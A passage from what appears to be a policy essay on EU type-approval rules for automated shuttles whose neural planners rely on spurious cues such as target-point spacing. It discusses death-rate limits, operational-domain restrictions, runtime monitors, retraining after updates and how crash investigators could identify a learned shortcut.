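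10⁻⁴ × 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ = 9 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour,

which is less than a tenth of the indicative limit. A new map supplier then spaces the points differently, so that the situation occurs once in 100 hours. The rate becomes

10⁻² × 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ = 9 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour,

or nine times the limit. The shuttle's software and driving skill haven't changed at all.

Supporters of the first view could reply that a lack of skill can be just as systematic. A camera that can't cope with low sun will fail on every west-facing road in the evening, and a new route with more such roads would also raise the death rate. They would be right that sensitivity to changed conditions isn't unique to wrong goals, and an approver should look for it in both cases.

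A stronger argument for the second view is how the fault must be repaired. More recordings of bends won't help if the target points in them are still close together. The manufacturer needs recordings in which the target point and the lane require different steering, or a network that receives its route in another form.

The rate is also hard to measure before approval. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets the indicative limit, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 shuttles running 12 hours a day would need about four and a half years to do that. The footnote allows other metrics, and manufacturers can use less serious events and simulations. But manufacturers must then show how this evidence relates to deaths on the road, and their argument can contain the same mistake as the delivery robot's safety case.

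The two views differ less than they seem to, because the approval authority could ask for a separate rate of harm in conflict cases. It would need to know how often the shuttle left its lane when the target point was near and when it was far away, but it wouldn't need a theory of goals or access to the network's internals. The EU already requires evidence on each safety-relevant scenario, which gives the authority a legal basis for this request if it treats the distant target point as a separate scenario.

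An authority can't list every cue in advance, so it is hard to decide which conflict cases to require. The manufacturer has the training data and can more easily find features that never varied in it. It could submit a list of these features with its application, and the authority could choose some to test without announcing which. The EU process already lets manufacturers retain confidential analyses and open them for inspection, which could address much of the concern they might have about revealing confidential information about their data.

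### Limits on use, monitors and software updates

A manufacturer that finds a shortcut could sometimes, instead of removing it before approval, limit the operational design domain to conditions in which the shortcut does no harm. The EU definition allows limits based on the presence or absence of certain "roadway characteristics" (Article 2, point 16). For example, the shuttle might operate only on routes where target points are at most a certain distance apart and lie in the correct lane.

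The vehicle must also recognise when it is about to leave its operational design domain and come to a safe stop at the boundary (Annex II, point 3). Recognising the limit is feasible for target points, because a simple program can measure their spacing before the shuttle sets off, but not for the lamp, because the robot would first have to identify the right door.

The EU tests have to confirm that a vehicle doesn't disrupt traffic by making too many emergency stops, so a manufacturer can't simply have the vehicle stop in its lane whenever a target point is doubtful.

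A runtime monitor is another option. In the driving experiments described earlier, TransFuser produced a fairly accurate map of the road while its planned path left the lane. The monitor, a separate program, could compare the planned path with that map and reject a path that crosses into oncoming traffic. This should work for the target-point shortcut because the monitor uses information that the planner did not use.

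A monitor would be less reliable if it used the same cue as the planner. For example, a monitor that used the target points to locate the lane would approve the wrong path. The EU requirement that a system diagnose its own "faults and failures" (Annex II, point 4.1.1) doesn't guarantee a useful monitor, because the planner reports high confidence and no component has failed.

Software updates weaken any evidence gathered before approval. Retraining the network to improve its behaviour near cyclists may unintentionally change what the vehicle does at bends, even if the manufacturer describes the update as minor.

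The EU regulation refers to UN Regulation No. 156 for the control of updates and requires a way to identify the software version. If new software alters a unit's function "as far as this Regulation is concerned", the identification must change too (Annex III, Part 2, point 3.4.5.3). People could disagree about whether this applies to a retrained network with the same inputs, outputs and official purpose. The rule for sensors is stricter. The manufacturer must notify the authority of changes to the components or their installation, and these changes are subject to further assessment. Part 2 has no equivalent provision for changes to training data.

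One provision could discourage retesting. When a manufacturer seeks a new approval to distinguish software on new vehicles from software on existing ones, it should avoid "duplication of tests" where possible, with the authority's agreement (Annex II, point 8.2.4). Skipping a repeat test is reasonable if the relevant software hasn't changed, but a lane-keeping test of a retrained network isn't a duplicate, because it tests a different policy. At a minimum, the manufacturer could rerun all its simulated conflict cases after each retraining and repeat a few of them on a track.

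The UN forum's rules will probably develop further. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation FIA, describes them as the start of an evolving framework rather than "definitive validation" of the technology. Requirements for retraining would be a sensible early addition.

### What would show that a cue caused a crash?

Under self-certification, regulators depend heavily on evidence from the road. Investigations and recalls also back up type approval, which will always miss some faults. But a report of what a vehicle did is rarely enough to identify a spurious cue.

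Suppose a shuttle enters a junction on red behind another car and hits a cyclist. It may have failed to detect the light, or detected it and misjudged the distance. It may also have learned to enter junctions whenever the car ahead does. The damage, the video and the position data could be the same in all three cases.

To distinguish the possible causes, an investigator would have to replay the scene with the same software and change one thing at a time. If the shuttle stops when the leading car is removed and enters again when the car is put back, the car is a likely cause. If it enters in both versions, the light or the braking deserves more attention. This would require the exact software version, the recorded sensor data and a simulator that reproduces the original failure. The EU rules require the software version number with every recorded event, but their list of required data elements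 doesn't include the camera images.

A software recall doesn't prove that the network relied on a spurious cue either. A manufacturer could add a separate rule that stops the shuttle at red lights without finding out why the network drove through them. The shuttle would be safer at traffic lights, but it might still follow the car ahead past a stop sign.
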